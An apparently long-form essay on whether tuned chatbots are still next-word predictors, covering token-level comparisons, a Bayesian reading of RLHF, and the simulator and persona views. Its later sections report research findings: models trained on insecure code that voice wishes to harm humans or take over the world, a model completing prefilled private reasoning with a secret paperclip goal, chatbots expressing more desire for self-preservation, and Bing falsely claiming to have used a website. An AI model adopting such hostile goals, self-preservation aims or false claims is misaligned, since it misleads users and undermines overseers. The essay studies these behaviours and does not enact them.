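A base model can help show how far to trust a tuned model's answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small base model, to adjust the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is much better at answering questions. The average gap between GPT-4o's confidence and its accuracy fell from 21.2% to 7.0%.

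### How many tokens change

Base and tuned models look much more alike when compared one token at a time. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, and checked where it ranked the chosen token. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%.

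The tokens further down the ranking mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and the openings of refusals. In an answer about dog breeds, the key word "Chihuahua" was also the base model's first choice. Lin and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mainly teaches a model an assistant's manner, and that the knowledge comes from pretraining. GPT-4's similar exam results before and after RLHF fit that conclusion. To test it further, Lin and colleagues gave base models a general instruction and three assistant-style example answers, without changing any weights. With these prompts, the base versions of Mistral 7B and the largest Llama 2 matched or outperformed the tuned versions on the researchers' own tests.

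These figures make "autocomplete" seem more apt than it did for the worked example, partly because the method gives the base model a lot of help. At every position the base model is given what the tuned model has written so far, so for most of the answer it is continuing a document that is plainly a helpful reply. Lin and colleagues found that the two models differed most near the start. In the 1880 example, any decent base model will continue "Rutherford" with "B. Hayes", so the two models disagree only on the first token. Even that wouldn't count as a large shift, because the answer was third on the base model's list, though it means the user gets a president's name instead of a worksheet.

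In a reply of 100 tokens, the base model would have ranked a different token first at about 22 positions, and any one of those tokens could have changed the rest of the reply.

The base model's probabilities make it fairly easy to predict where the base and tuned models will disagree. *Nudging* (2024) found that the base model gave its most likely token a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included more than 80% of the positions where the tuned model's most likely token was different. So post-training usually leaves the most likely token unchanged when the base model gives it a probability close to 1, and has the most influence where several continuations are plausible.

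The newest count is in *The Imitation Game* (September 2026), which applied Lin and colleagues' method to mathematics and reasoning problems. After fine-tuning on example solutions, the tuned model's token was the base model's first choice at 78.9% of positions and outside its top three at 5.5%. Reinforcement learning was more selective, mainly affecting tokens related to calculation, tracking conditions and making decisions.

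How much the changed tokens matter is more important than how many change. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, studied reinforcement learning on competition mathematics, with rewards for answers a program can check. It compared the model's entire probability distribution at each position before and after training. The distributions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions with one training recipe and at more than 98% with another.

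The team then swapped tokens between the models. When they replaced a small fraction of the tokens in the base model's solutions with the tuned model's choices, accuracy rose towards the tuned model's level as they replaced more. When they put a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the tuned model's solutions, accuracy fell back to the base model's level. So a tuned model can match its base model at nearly every token and still be far better at solving problems. The experiment also supports those who stress continuity, because the tuned model mostly chose tokens that were already plausible under the base model.

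### The tuned model as a predictor of approved text

Someone who thinks that a model is still a predictor after RLHF can accept all the mathematics above. The optimum multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor and then rescales the results, which is also how Bayes' rule updates a forecast on new evidence. Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF is better understood as this kind of update. The starting model supplies the prior, the reward serves as the evidence, and the tuned model approximates the updated distribution.

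In the 1880 example, a plain text predictor with a filter behind it would give users the same answers in the same proportions as the tuned model. If the unmodified base model continues the question 1,000 times, the filter keeps all 100 answers of "Rutherford B. Hayes" and keeps each of the other continuations with a probability of e^(−3), about 5%. Around 30 of the 600 lists of questions and 15 of the 300 page references remain. Hayes then makes up 100 of the 145 remaining texts, or 0.69, exactly as in the tuned model.

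On this view the tuned model still predicts text, but from a collection that people have filtered by approval. It predicts that collection better than the base model does, with a loss of 0.82 nats against 1.82. This view differs from the idea that the model predicts what a character called the assistant would say. Korbak and colleagues add that training on the reward alone makes models degenerate, while some methods that steer a model towards a target distribution without reinforcement learning give comparable results. They conclude that RLHF works more because it keeps the model close to a distribution than because it maximises reward.

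The psychologist Zhicheng Lin stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) that fine-tuning and RLHF change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. A real assistant is therefore not an unchanged predictor with a filter added. The equivalence between the two concerns only their answers, and it is exact only if training reaches the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues calculated the optimum for a small GPT-2 with a known reward and found that their usual amount of training, two million continuations, left a significant gap. Longer training closed most of it.

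The equivalence is most informative when β is large. The evidence is then weak, and the tuned model stays near the base model, as in the β = 10 column of the table. Developers have often chosen much smaller values. Ziegler and colleagues scaled their rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 and used β = 0.1 for news summaries. At the optimum, if one summary scores one standard deviation higher than another, tuning multiplies its probability relative to the other by e^10, about 22,000. For Reddit posts they used 0.03, which makes the factor about 300 trillion. This is still a Bayesian update in form, but the starting model's probabilities have little effect on which summary is likelier after tuning.

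Short training also keeps a model close to where it started, whatever the value of β. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. But a model whose training stops early hasn't reached the optimum, so it is close to a predictor but isn't exactly the updated predictor in the formula. A model also doesn't always drift far without a penalty, since the recipe that left 83% of positions almost unchanged in the Alibaba team's study had no KL penalty.

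Treating the reward as evidence has a further problem, because developers decide what to reward, whereas a weather forecaster who hears that it is raining next door has learned something about the world. For any policy π that gives only answers the base model p might have given, a developer can set r(y) = β · log(π(y)/p(y)), and the formula will produce that policy. Even a system that always replied "Chester Arthur", who took office in 1881, would be the base model conditioned on something. Likewise, the chain rule gives next-token probabilities for a novelist without explaining how she writes. The Bayesian description is informative when the tuned model stays close to the base model, because how documents usually continue is then a good guide to what the assistant will write. With a small β and long training, it can be a poor guide.

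## 2022 to 2023: the description passes to ChatGPT

OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT, dated 30 November 2022, does not mention next-word prediction. OpenAI (2022) called the system a sibling of InstructGPT and began its account of the methods with RLHF. Trainers now ranked alternative replies from conversations with the chatbot.

OpenAI also traced some of ChatGPT's faults to this later training. It admitted that the system sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, and said this was hard to fix because reinforcement learning had no source of truth and a model trained to be more cautious would decline questions it could answer correctly. Example answers could also mislead the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, not on what the trainer knows. For example, if a trainer who knows the name of a village's mayor writes it down, a model that has never come across the village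 can only learn to produce a name anyway. ChatGPT was also wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

Some early news reports mentioned that OpenAI had used RLHF. Popular Science's *OpenAI's new chatbot offers solid conversations and fewer hot takes* did, although it described the conversations that trainers wrote themselves as part of the reinforcement learning, which was a separate stage. About a week after the launch, a million people had signed up, according to *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Most of them had presumably never used a base model.

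### Explaining ChatGPT with older models

The blog post *GPT3 is Just Spicy Autocomplete* (2023) contains an interview with a chatbot. Asked whether it was just a fancy version of autocomplete, the bot answered that it was a chatbot "designed to answer questions and provide information". It then agreed that its developers should hire journalists and promised to pass the idea on and report back, though it almost certainly could do neither. The blogger told it that it was just spicy autocomplete, which is the "nothing more" claim, and did not mention its training.

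The false promises are a good reason not to trust the bot, but they don't show that it is just autocomplete, since people make promises like that too. The post calls the system GPT-3 throughout, but it was probably a tuned model, because the original GPT-3 would have needed a prompt laid out like a script to keep up an interview.

Ted Chiang, a science-fiction writer, made a more careful comparison in "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web", which The New Yorker published on 9 February 2023. He began with a photocopier at a German construction company that had copied a floor plan of three rooms of different sizes and labelled all three 14.13 square metres. The machine saved memory by storing similar-looking parts of the image only once. Chiang suggested that ChatGPT similarly holds a compressed copy of the web, and that its invented facts are like the wrong room sizes, which were clearly legible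 but incorrect.

Chiang argued from the training claim and came close to the "nothing more" claim. He did not discuss human feedback. His main test of understanding was arithmetic. The best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out the rules of arithmetic and store those, so a model that had compressed its training text very well should be able to add. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but got only about 10% of five-digit sums right, so Chiang concluded that it had not worked out the rules.

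That result is about GPT-3, not ChatGPT, the subject of Chiang's essay. It may well have held for both, since OpenAI's trainers were not mainly teaching arithmetic, but he would have had to check. The image of a blurry copy also leaves out the most obvious difference between the two systems, which is that ChatGPT would write a story when asked for one. A blurry copy of the web should respond with more such requests, as GPT-3 did to the request about the frog in ancient Greece.

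A few days later, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram published a long article called "What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?" He answered that it adds one word at a time, which is the output claim. He illustrated this with the phrase "The best thing about AI is its ability to", for which the most likely next words were "learn" at 4.5% and "predict" at 3.5%. Those numbers came from GPT-2, which he used because it was small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

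The output claim is still true after this substitution, because both systems generate text by the same loop. But Wolfram also made the function claim, which is about what the probabilities mean. *The idea that ChatGPT is simply "predicting" the next word* (Benzon, 2023) quotes a video from the same period in which he described ChatGPT as always working out how text on the web and in millions of books would typically continue from the prompt. That describes GPT-2 well, but after RLHF a model's probabilities also depend on which answers people prefer.

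Wolfram described that stage, the training on human ratings, towards the end of his article. He wrote that it seemed to have made a big difference to how human the output was, but he did not revise his earlier account of what the system is always trying to do.

On 8 March 2023, The New York Times published "The False Promise of ChatGPT" by the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull. They called ChatGPT "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching" that extrapolates the most likely response, a description that combines the function claim with the "nothing more" claim. In their view, such a system can at best describe and predict, while a human mind can also explain. It might predict that a dropped apple will fall, but a person can say that gravity made it fall and would do the same to any object.

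They also argued that these programs can learn a language no human could acquire as easily as they learn a real one, and therefore reveal little about human language. This argument does not depend on autocomplete. It is a claim about what the architecture can learn, and someone could test it without settling what ChatGPT is for.

Their article treats post-training only as a restriction. They wrote that the programmers had kept ChatGPT away from controversial subjects, and printed an exchange in which it declined to take a moral position on making Mars habitable. They read this as moral indifference. But a base model will readily continue an essay on either side of that question, so the refusal probably came from post-training and is poor evidence that the system only extrapolates the most likely text.

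### Why the description stuck

People carried the description over to ChatGPT, but their reasons are harder to document. Several habits would have made it easy, though how much each one mattered is conjecture.

One reason the description passed to ChatGPT was that OpenAI kept the vocabulary of its older product. Developers had used GPT-3 through a service that returned a "text completion". ChatGPT's launch post still used the word, describing how OpenAI sampled "several alternative completions" for trainers to rank, although these were a chatbot's replies to a person. Readers who already knew GPT-3 could take this to mean that ChatGPT was the same text box with a new design.

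The names were confusing too. The Decoder headlined its article *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, using the base model's name for the product. OpenAI said it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a model in the "GPT-3.5 series". Developers knew the largest GPT-3 base model as "davinci", while text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were tuned models. In the forum discussion *Have your timelines changed as a result of ChatGPT*, one user treated text-davinci-003 as effectively ChatGPT. Another inspected the data that the web page sent to OpenAI's servers and thought ChatGPT might be a different model.

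In early 2023, a commenter under Benzon's post explained RLHF in some detail but believed that OpenAI had only hinted at using it for ChatGPT, even though the launch post had stated it outright. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, may have added to the confusion. Around the same time, he wrote that language models were indeed "just being programmed to try to predict the next word", though he added that this was less of a put-down than some people thought.

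Journalists also need short definitions. In *Most Americans don't trust AI, chatbots or search results*, an Associated Press story from September 2024, Swenson and Sanders (2024) reported a poll about election information. They explained the technology in one sentence, which attributed both the sophisticated answers and the errors of AI models to their ability to "predict the most plausible next word in a sentence". They did not mention post-training, perhaps because a reward model takes longer to explain than next-word prediction.

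*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) makes the same comparison briefly but accurately, by limiting it to one stage of training. It says that pretraining "intuitively resembles the autocomplete task", which is the training claim. Only the word "pretraining" marks that limit, but it means little to a newspaper reader who has not heard of the other stages.

Finally, the description was useful as a warning. In the AP's poll, about two-thirds of American adults had little or no confidence that AI chatbots and search results were reliable, and only 8% thought that chatbots' answers were always or often based on fact. People who hear "It only predicts plausible words" quickly learn that a fluent answer may be false, and ChatGPT's answers often were. The description doesn't fully explain those errors. OpenAI had blamed some of them on the later training, and a user who thinks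 only of autocomplete has no reason to expect long answers that result from raters' preference for length. But the warning still kept people out of trouble, which is mainly what people who repeat a warning care about.

### Hinton: autocomplete, but not "just"

Some critics of the description accepted that a chatbot is autocomplete but denied that this makes it shallow, while others denied that the word describes ChatGPT. The first reply is about what prediction requires, so it applies to GPT-3 as much as to ChatGPT. The second is about the function claim and would leave GPT-3 as autocomplete, at least when the reply relies on ChatGPT's training with human feedback. Someone could accept either reply without the other. For example, they could accept the second but still think ChatGPT is shallow, because rewarding whole answers might only make a shallow system more agreeable.

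Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently left Google, gave the best-known version of the first reply in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, a New Yorker profile (Rothman, 2023). People say it's just glorified autocomplete, he said, but to be really good at predicting the next word, "you have to understand what's being said. That's the only way." He argued that training a system to predict well therefore forces it to understand, and that people who dismiss it as autocomplete "didn't think through what it means to have a really good autocomplete."

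A system can predict text better than people do without understanding it better, so whether "really good" prediction shows understanding depends on how good it is. In the guessing game that Shlegeris and colleagues ran, even a very small model beat every human player, and nobody would say that it understood the texts better than they did.

This is likely because pretraining averages the loss over all tokens. Two models might differ on only one token in a thousand, which a reader can guess only by following the argument of the text. If the model that follows the argument gives the true token a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, their losses on that token are 0.11 and 2.30. Averaged over all thousand tokens, the difference is about 0.002. If the average loss is around 2, the loss of the model that doesn't follow the argument is only about a tenth of a percent higher.

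Given the same numbers, Hinton could still be right about much larger models. Once a model has learned spelling and stock phrases, it has little left to gain from them, so more of the remaining improvement has to come from the hard tokens. Training keeps rewarding small gains, but that doesn't guarantee the model will make them, so "forcing" is too strong a word.

Chiang had used nearly the same premise nine months earlier, when he wrote that the best compression of arithmetic comes from learning its rules. He and Hinton disagreed about whether the models had learned such rules. Chiang looked at GPT-3's mistakes, which is a sensible way to find out but can only answer the question for GPT-3.

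Hinton also had some direct evidence. He had once answered an interview request from Fox News with the sentence "Fox News is an oxy moron", and he asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. Its first explanation was that the sentence implied Fox News was fake news. After he pointed out the space before "moron", its second was that Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin. Hinton was astonished. This is a single anecdote, and he had to give a hint, but it tests understanding directly instead of inferring it from how the system was trained.

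The statistician Andrew Gelman disputed the premise in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"*, because he thought Hinton was wrong about people more than about chatbots. Gelman wrote that he often does something like autocomplete himself in research meetings. A colleague describes a problem, it reminds him of an earlier one, and he talks about that instead. His answers are often useful even though he has only a shallow understanding of the new problem. At some point he has to stop and reason it through, which feels as different to him as running does from jogging.

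If Gelman is right, good responses don't always require much understanding, so Hinton cannot infer understanding from them alone. But Gelman was judging his own thinking by how it felt, and one commenter replied that careful reasoning might also be association, only experienced differently. Gelman's example also concerns helpful remarks in a meeting, whereas Hinton spoke of predicting extremely well. To predict what Gelman says after thinking carefully, a system would need some way to reach the same conclusions.

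Another commenter objected to the words "the only way", which Hinton had not justified and on which his whole argument depended. One could equally start from the premise that ChatGPT doesn't understand, observe that it predicts very well, and conclude that understanding is not the only way to do so. The logic of this objection is fair, though Hinton's claim has some support, since a simple table of word sequences could never be large enough to predict that well. But there are many possible methods between a table and understanding, and he did not rule them out.

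In the discussion on Gelman's blog, people may also have mistaken the effects of post-training for autocomplete. A teacher wrote that ChatGPT's prose resembled student essays with "Excellent form, no substance", and wondered whether such students write the way a chatbot does. Someone who had used the earlier davinci model replied that OpenAI had made ChatGPT dull with RLHF, and that davinci, given a few lines to establish a pattern, would write a dialogue between Aristotle and Donkey Kong about neuropsychology. If that is right, the flat prose came from RLHF, and davinci, which was trained only on prediction, wrote livelier prose.

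Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had criticised GPT-3 in 2020, had rejected Hinton's conclusion before Hinton gave the interview. In January 2023 he told the journalist Ezra Klein that the systems were "just trying to autocomplete our sentences" and remained unreliable because they lacked models of the world. Elsewhere he granted that each new model was more likely to be right than the last, but he attributed this mainly to larger collections of data about how people use words, so on his view prediction can keep improving without understanding.

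Marcus's explanation, a larger collection of text, fails for InstructGPT, which he included among the improved models. InstructGPT started from GPT-3's weights, and even a much smaller version beat GPT-3 in human ratings. But the improvement was mostly in following instructions, so it doesn't show that InstructGPT had a better model of the world. Marcus's evidence about reliability is more relevant, because a system that fails when someone rewords a question has at best a patchy understanding of it, however well it predicts on average.

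### Benzon and the story that seemed planned

Bill Benzon, who had spent years studying how stories work, disagreed in an early 2023 LessWrong post whose title called the next-word description "at best, misleading". He accepted that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT by having it predict the next word over billions of words, and he left out all later training, including human feedback. He argued that training a model and running it are different processes, and that one can't work out what the finished weights do just by knowing the training task.

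Benzon objected to Wolfram's remark that ChatGPT has no "global plan". His evidence came from typing "tell me a story" into well over a dozen separate sessions. The stories kept following the same course: an opening situation, a disturbance, a plan, the carrying out of the plan and a celebration. He thought something like this course was already in place when ChatGPT produced the first words. He compared it to improvising a jazz solo, when he doesn't know which notes are coming but knows from the conventions of the tune when he has to finish.

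Commenters pointed out that a story can have a standard shape without anyone having planned it. If a person writes the first half of such a story and asks the model to finish it, the model will probably supply the usual second half, although it cannot have planned the first. Several thought that very good next-word prediction would produce just such stories, and one added that, by the chain rule of probability, drawing one word at a time can yield whole texts with the right overall structure. Benzon's stories could therefore have come from either a plan or a habit.

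The commenters also argued about where a plan could be stored. After each token, the model gets only the text so far. One commenter concluded that the model has to rebuild any plan from scratch for every word, and that the plan could change completely along the way. Another replied that rebuilding is less drastic than this suggests. When the model runs on "Once upon a time", it computes exactly the same internal values for "Once upon a" as it did one step earlier, and adds new ones for "time". If those values contain something like a plan, it will still be there at the next step.

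One commenter suggested asking ChatGPT to think of a number between 1 and 100 and say only "Ready", then questioning it about the number. He expected that it would not have chosen a number when it said "Ready", and that different questions would lead it to different numbers. Testing this would require running the model repeatedly from the same state, which ordinary users could not do. A model could in principle compute a number at "Ready" and use it later. But chance affects only which tokens the program draws, so the model, unlike a person, would have to arrive at the same number every time the conversation so far was the same.

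Defenders of the next-word description also argued that it was useful in practice. The model does better when it writes out its reasoning before the answer, because it carries nothing forward except text and what it can recompute from text. Someone who pictures it producing one token at a time would expect this, while Benzon's talk of plans gave no such guidance. The argument supports the output claim, and it applies equally to tuned and base models.

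Commenters brought up human feedback. One objected that Benzon had lumped ChatGPT together with early GPT-3, although only GPT-3 was purely a next-token model. Benzon asked whether the core of the system wasn't much the same, and another commenter answered with an example. In it, a base model starts a story with "Once" 10% of the time and with "Happy" 5% of the time. During RLHF, the stories that begin with "Once" are generic and get high rewards, while those that begin with "Happy" are failed imitations of Tolstoy and get low rewards. After many updates, the model might begin with "Once" 90% of the time and "Happy" only 1%.

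So the probability of the first word has changed because of how stories turned out hundreds of words later. That is a better objection to Wolfram's account than the shape of Benzon's stories. The commenter avoided calling the result a plan. Another commenter agreed that feedback applies to whole texts but pointed out that a model can take each step of a sensible plan without forming one, since it may only have learned that "Once" is a good way to begin.

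## The case that a tuned assistant still predicts text

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, thought that human feedback changed little about how to describe these systems. His essay "Talking about Large Language Models" first appeared in December 2022, and Communications of the ACM published it in February 2024. Suppose someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model continues with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan writes that, in an important sense, the person has asked which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of the vast public corpus of English text, rather than who walked on the Moon.

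Shanahan says the same of "Twinkle, twinkle" and of a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring. A reader knows that the Moon landing happened, that Tolkien invented Frodo, and that the little star comes from a rhyme, but the model produces all three continuations by the same procedure. He therefore distinguishes knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing where Burundi is.

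Shanahan makes the output claim and the function claim, but only part of the "nothing more" claim. He accepts that a model can use next-token prediction to solve reasoning problems that are new to it, though unreliably. He also says he is not arguing that a system built on a language model could never have beliefs.

### The footnote on fine-tuning

A footnote adds that the point "holds even if an LLM is fine-tuned", for example with RLHF. Shanahan defends this claim with the example of Boris Frump, an invented and polarizing politician. A base model that continues "Boris Frump is a" might be equally likely to produce a compliment or an obscenity. If the company tells its raters to favour neutral answers, the tuned model might write "a well-known politician" instead. Shanahan concludes that the user is now asking a slightly different question: which words that raters would approve of are most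 likely to follow? He calls the result a model of human language that training has "slightly skewed".

A fine-tuned model still outputs probabilities for the next token, but they no longer describe the public corpus. In Shanahan's example, the tuned model's most likely continuation is neither of the two that the base model ranked highest, so its probabilities don't estimate what people have written about Frump. The Moon example doesn't show this change because the answer is Armstrong whether one goes by the corpus, the raters or the history books. The corpus and the raters differ on the false sentence about vaccines and autism that Mitchell gave to GPT-2, which raters would presumably want an assistant to correct.

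Shanahan suggests another way to describe a tuned model in terms of its training data. He writes that it is equivalent to a base model whose training data includes enough extra texts by raters or users to outweigh the continuations that people like less. In the 1880 example, suppose 1,000 documents contain the question and 100 of them continue with "Rutherford B. Hayes". A pure predictor would need about 1,900 more documents that give the answer to match the tuned model's 0.69, and about 2.2 million more to match the version with β = 0.3. The equivalence holds in both cases, but the second would require about 2,200 invented documents for every real one, which is far more than a slight skew.

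He also describes a thought experiment that weakens his own position. In it, a model starts with random weights, and a vast number of raters reward it over geological time, first for stray words, then for phrases and finally for whole sentences. Shanahan thinks its abilities would end up comparable to those of an ordinary base model, and he concludes that what the finished model is like matters more than how it was made. That seems right, but he opens the magazine version by advising readers to keep in mind the training objective, which he gives as next-token prediction, and the imagined model never had that objective.

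### The model and the system around it

The best way to repair Shanahan's argument is to drop its reference to the training corpus. His underlying objection is that a bare model (the architecture and its trained weights) has nothing outside the text to check its words against. Some raters may have looked up the facts before ranking answers, and their rankings then shaped the weights. But after training, even a heavily tuned model computes its probabilities from the text it receives without checking them against the world, just as a base model does.

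The repaired argument no longer has much to do with prediction. A prisoner without books can't check who walked on the Moon either, yet people would say she knows. Shanahan would answer that she learned to use words like "true" among people who shared a world with her and could settle disagreements by looking. That is a serious difference between her and a language model, but it arises because the model learned language through text alone, and it would apply equally to the model that the patient raters built from random weights.

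Shanahan also separates the bare model from the system that contains it. Software that only passes messages between a user and a model adds nothing that counts as belief. If the system can consult outside sources and revise its answers, he finds the word "belief" a little less misleading. He is similarly cautious about systems with cameras or robot bodies, because their language models still learned from text. Many assistants can now search the web and run code, so by his own reasoning, his argument is weaker against them than against the ChatGPT of 2022, though it still applies to the bare models inside them.

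### The assistant as a character

Other defenders of the description still hold that the model predicts, but they have changed their account of what it predicts. They see the assistant as a character in a script, and the model as the writer who works out the character's next line.

Ben Schmidt gave a short version of this argument in a blog post, *You've never talked to a language model*, on 19 February 2023. That week, people were discussing Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, which had declared its love for the journalist Kevin Roose. Schmidt wrote that the model is in effect predicting both sides of the conversation, although the software only lets it write one. He compared this to turning the board round in the middle of a chess game, which would confuse two human players but not two chess programs. He concluded that the model is the author of a character, the chatbot, which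 is no more a real person than Hamlet is.

This explains some of Bing's behaviour rather well. After confessing a secret love, Bing kept returning to the subject, as a character who had made such a confession usually would. It also falsely claimed to have used a website to decode a message, which Schmidt attributed to the model writing a character more capable than the system was.

*Simulators*, by a writer using the name Janus, had presented a longer and more theoretical version in September 2022, before ChatGPT. It distinguished the simulator (the trained model) from the simulacra (the characters and scenes the model generates). Janus compared the model to the laws of physics. When a student gets an exam question wrong, nobody blames the laws of physics, although they governed every movement of the student's pen. Likewise, a model can write a character with any goal or belief, including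 a stupid one, without having that goal or belief.

Janus's case depended partly on how base models learn. During pretraining the model never adds its own words to the text, so training can't reward it for steering the text. Reinforcement learning on whole answers can reward such steering. Janus defined a simulator by its predictive training and contrasted it with systems trained to maximise a reward. By that definition, ChatGPT started out as a simulator but may not be one now.

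Readers disagreed about whether the idea worked even for base models. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the central thesis was wrong because prediction can require more than imitation. For example, a web page might list a large number followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the page only had to multiply the primes, but a model predicting the text from left to right would have to factor the number.

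Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defended the idea as a rule of thumb. He suggested working out what real process probably produced the text so far, then expecting the model to write what that process would write next. Habryka replied that this just restates the training task, like predicting that a chess program will play the move most likely to win. Shah made his claim only for base models and agreed that it does not work after RLHF.

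Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) give the most widely read academic version of this case in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, which appeared in Nature later that year. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions agrees to think of an object and answers yes or no until the user gives up and asks what it was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. A person who had chosen an object at the start could not do that. They suggest that the chatbot's character is open in the same way, with many characters possible and each new line ruling some out.

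Regenerating a reply also helps to distinguish between kinds of false statement. A model that is making something up will give different answers each time. A model that is playing a well-informed person, but whose training data ends before the 2022 World Cup, will keep naming France as the champions.

Shanahan and colleagues made more cautious claims about tuned assistants than those in the 2022 footnote. They focused on the base model, and wrote that the effect of reinforcement learning on the metaphor was "unclear" and that the distinction between simulator and simulacra "may start to break down". They still recommended talking of role play after RLHF, since some forms of that training had made chatbots express more desire for self-preservation. They thought it no wiser to take such statements literally from a tuned model than from a base model.

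### What post-training does to the character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, extends the idea to tuned assistants. It argues that pretraining teaches a model to write many different characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. In this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give this reply to this message. This is close to the Bayesian reading of RLHF, with characters in place of whole answers.

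A small calculation shows how an example about one subject could affect all the others. Suppose a model starts out 95% sure that the assistant is competent and honest, 4% that it is sloppy and 1% that it is malicious. Asked for ordinary code, the honest character slips in a security hole 1% of the time, the sloppy one 30% and the malicious one 60%. Multiply each starting probability by the chance of a hole, once per example, and rescale:

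| | At the start | After 1 example | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Sloppy | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Malicious | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.67 |

After three insecure programs, malice is the best explanation, and a malicious character will also give nasty answers about things other than code. But if the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, all three characters would supply it equally often, so the probabilities would not change. Real training adjusts weights in small steps and doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly.

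Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests, and it began to express a wish to harm humans or take over the world. When researchers used essentially the same code but changed the requests to ask for insecure code, the model did not become broadly hostile. This comparison is the best evidence for the character view. The code hardly changed, so simply learning to produce more code of that kind would not explain the difference.

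In another experiment, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was correct in 1880. The model had apparently treated the bird names as evidence that the speaker lived in the nineteenth century.

A model can also learn a behaviour from descriptions of it. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of it doing so. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, points out that the model could have done this without taking itself to be Pangolin. Someone who hears that they have a certain way of asking questions has no reason to start doing it deliberately, but they might tell an actor playing them to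 do it.

Tuned models also go back to continuing documents when the chat format is missing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers that separate the user's message from the reply. The model continued with a quotation mark, closing brackets and the settings of a Python notebook, as though the request were a line in someone's file. GPT-2 had treated Piper's request for iambic pentameter in much the same way. An assistant released in 2026 can still behave like a base model, though only in a situation ordinary users rarely meet.

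Some behaviour seems to come directly from fiction. Researchers wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, with words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and the model supplied the goal of making paperclips. Stories about AI taking over the world often use that example, and it is hard to see what part of training would have rewarded that answer.

Evidence from inside the models is mixed. In GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern of internal activity that increased after training on a narrow task made the model hostile. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary documents. Hostile answers became more common when the researchers strengthened the pattern and less common when they weakened it. This connects the assistant's behaviour to characters in the pretraining text.

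*Whether, Not Which* (2026) also claims support for the persona selection model, because simple classifiers could detect emotion from the internal values of both base and tuned models. This is much weaker evidence, since a model needs to recognise emotion to predict almost any novel or angry email, whether or not its assistant is a character. Marks and colleagues also warn that representations left over from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

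The word "selection" may also oversimplify what training does. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) still presents the idea as a hypothesis, and describes the assistant as a combination of fragments from many speakers. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that training can make a model respond more strongly to personas in general but less strongly to a particular attribute.

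### Tuned models that predict badly

If a tuned model still predicts both sides of a conversation, it should predict the user's side about as well as a base model does. Marks and colleagues tested this with a message in which a user offers one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a math problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result of the flip, so the next word was still part of the user's turn. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%.

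The researchers repeated the test in 50 versions, pairing each of five tasks the model preferred with each of five it disliked, and swapping which task went with heads. The tuned model consistently gave a higher probability to the side that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%. The difference therefore came from post-training, and it appeared in words the assistant was not supposed to be writing.

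Marks and colleagues accept this as evidence against the extreme view that a tuned model is purely a predictor. They suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or that the model has learned to predict stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. Both explanations are compatible with the idea of a character, but under either one the model still predicts coin flips badly.

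*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, which tested how well 120 pairs of base and tuned models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. In one game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value with each round. At each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the game so far, and recorded its probabilities for words such as "accept" and "reject". They then measured how closely these probabilities matched what people had done. The base model did better in 213 comparisons and the tuned model in 22.

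Base models still won about five times as often when both models received plain text or both received the tuned model's chat format, so the prompt format did not explain the result. In two of the games, the researchers asked the models outright to predict what a human would do, and the base models won 105 to 3. When the models were told to play a selfish person, the base models won 100 to 6. These instructions should have helped a tuned model that could play any character on request, so post-training seems to have narrowed the range of people the tuned model can convincingly predict.

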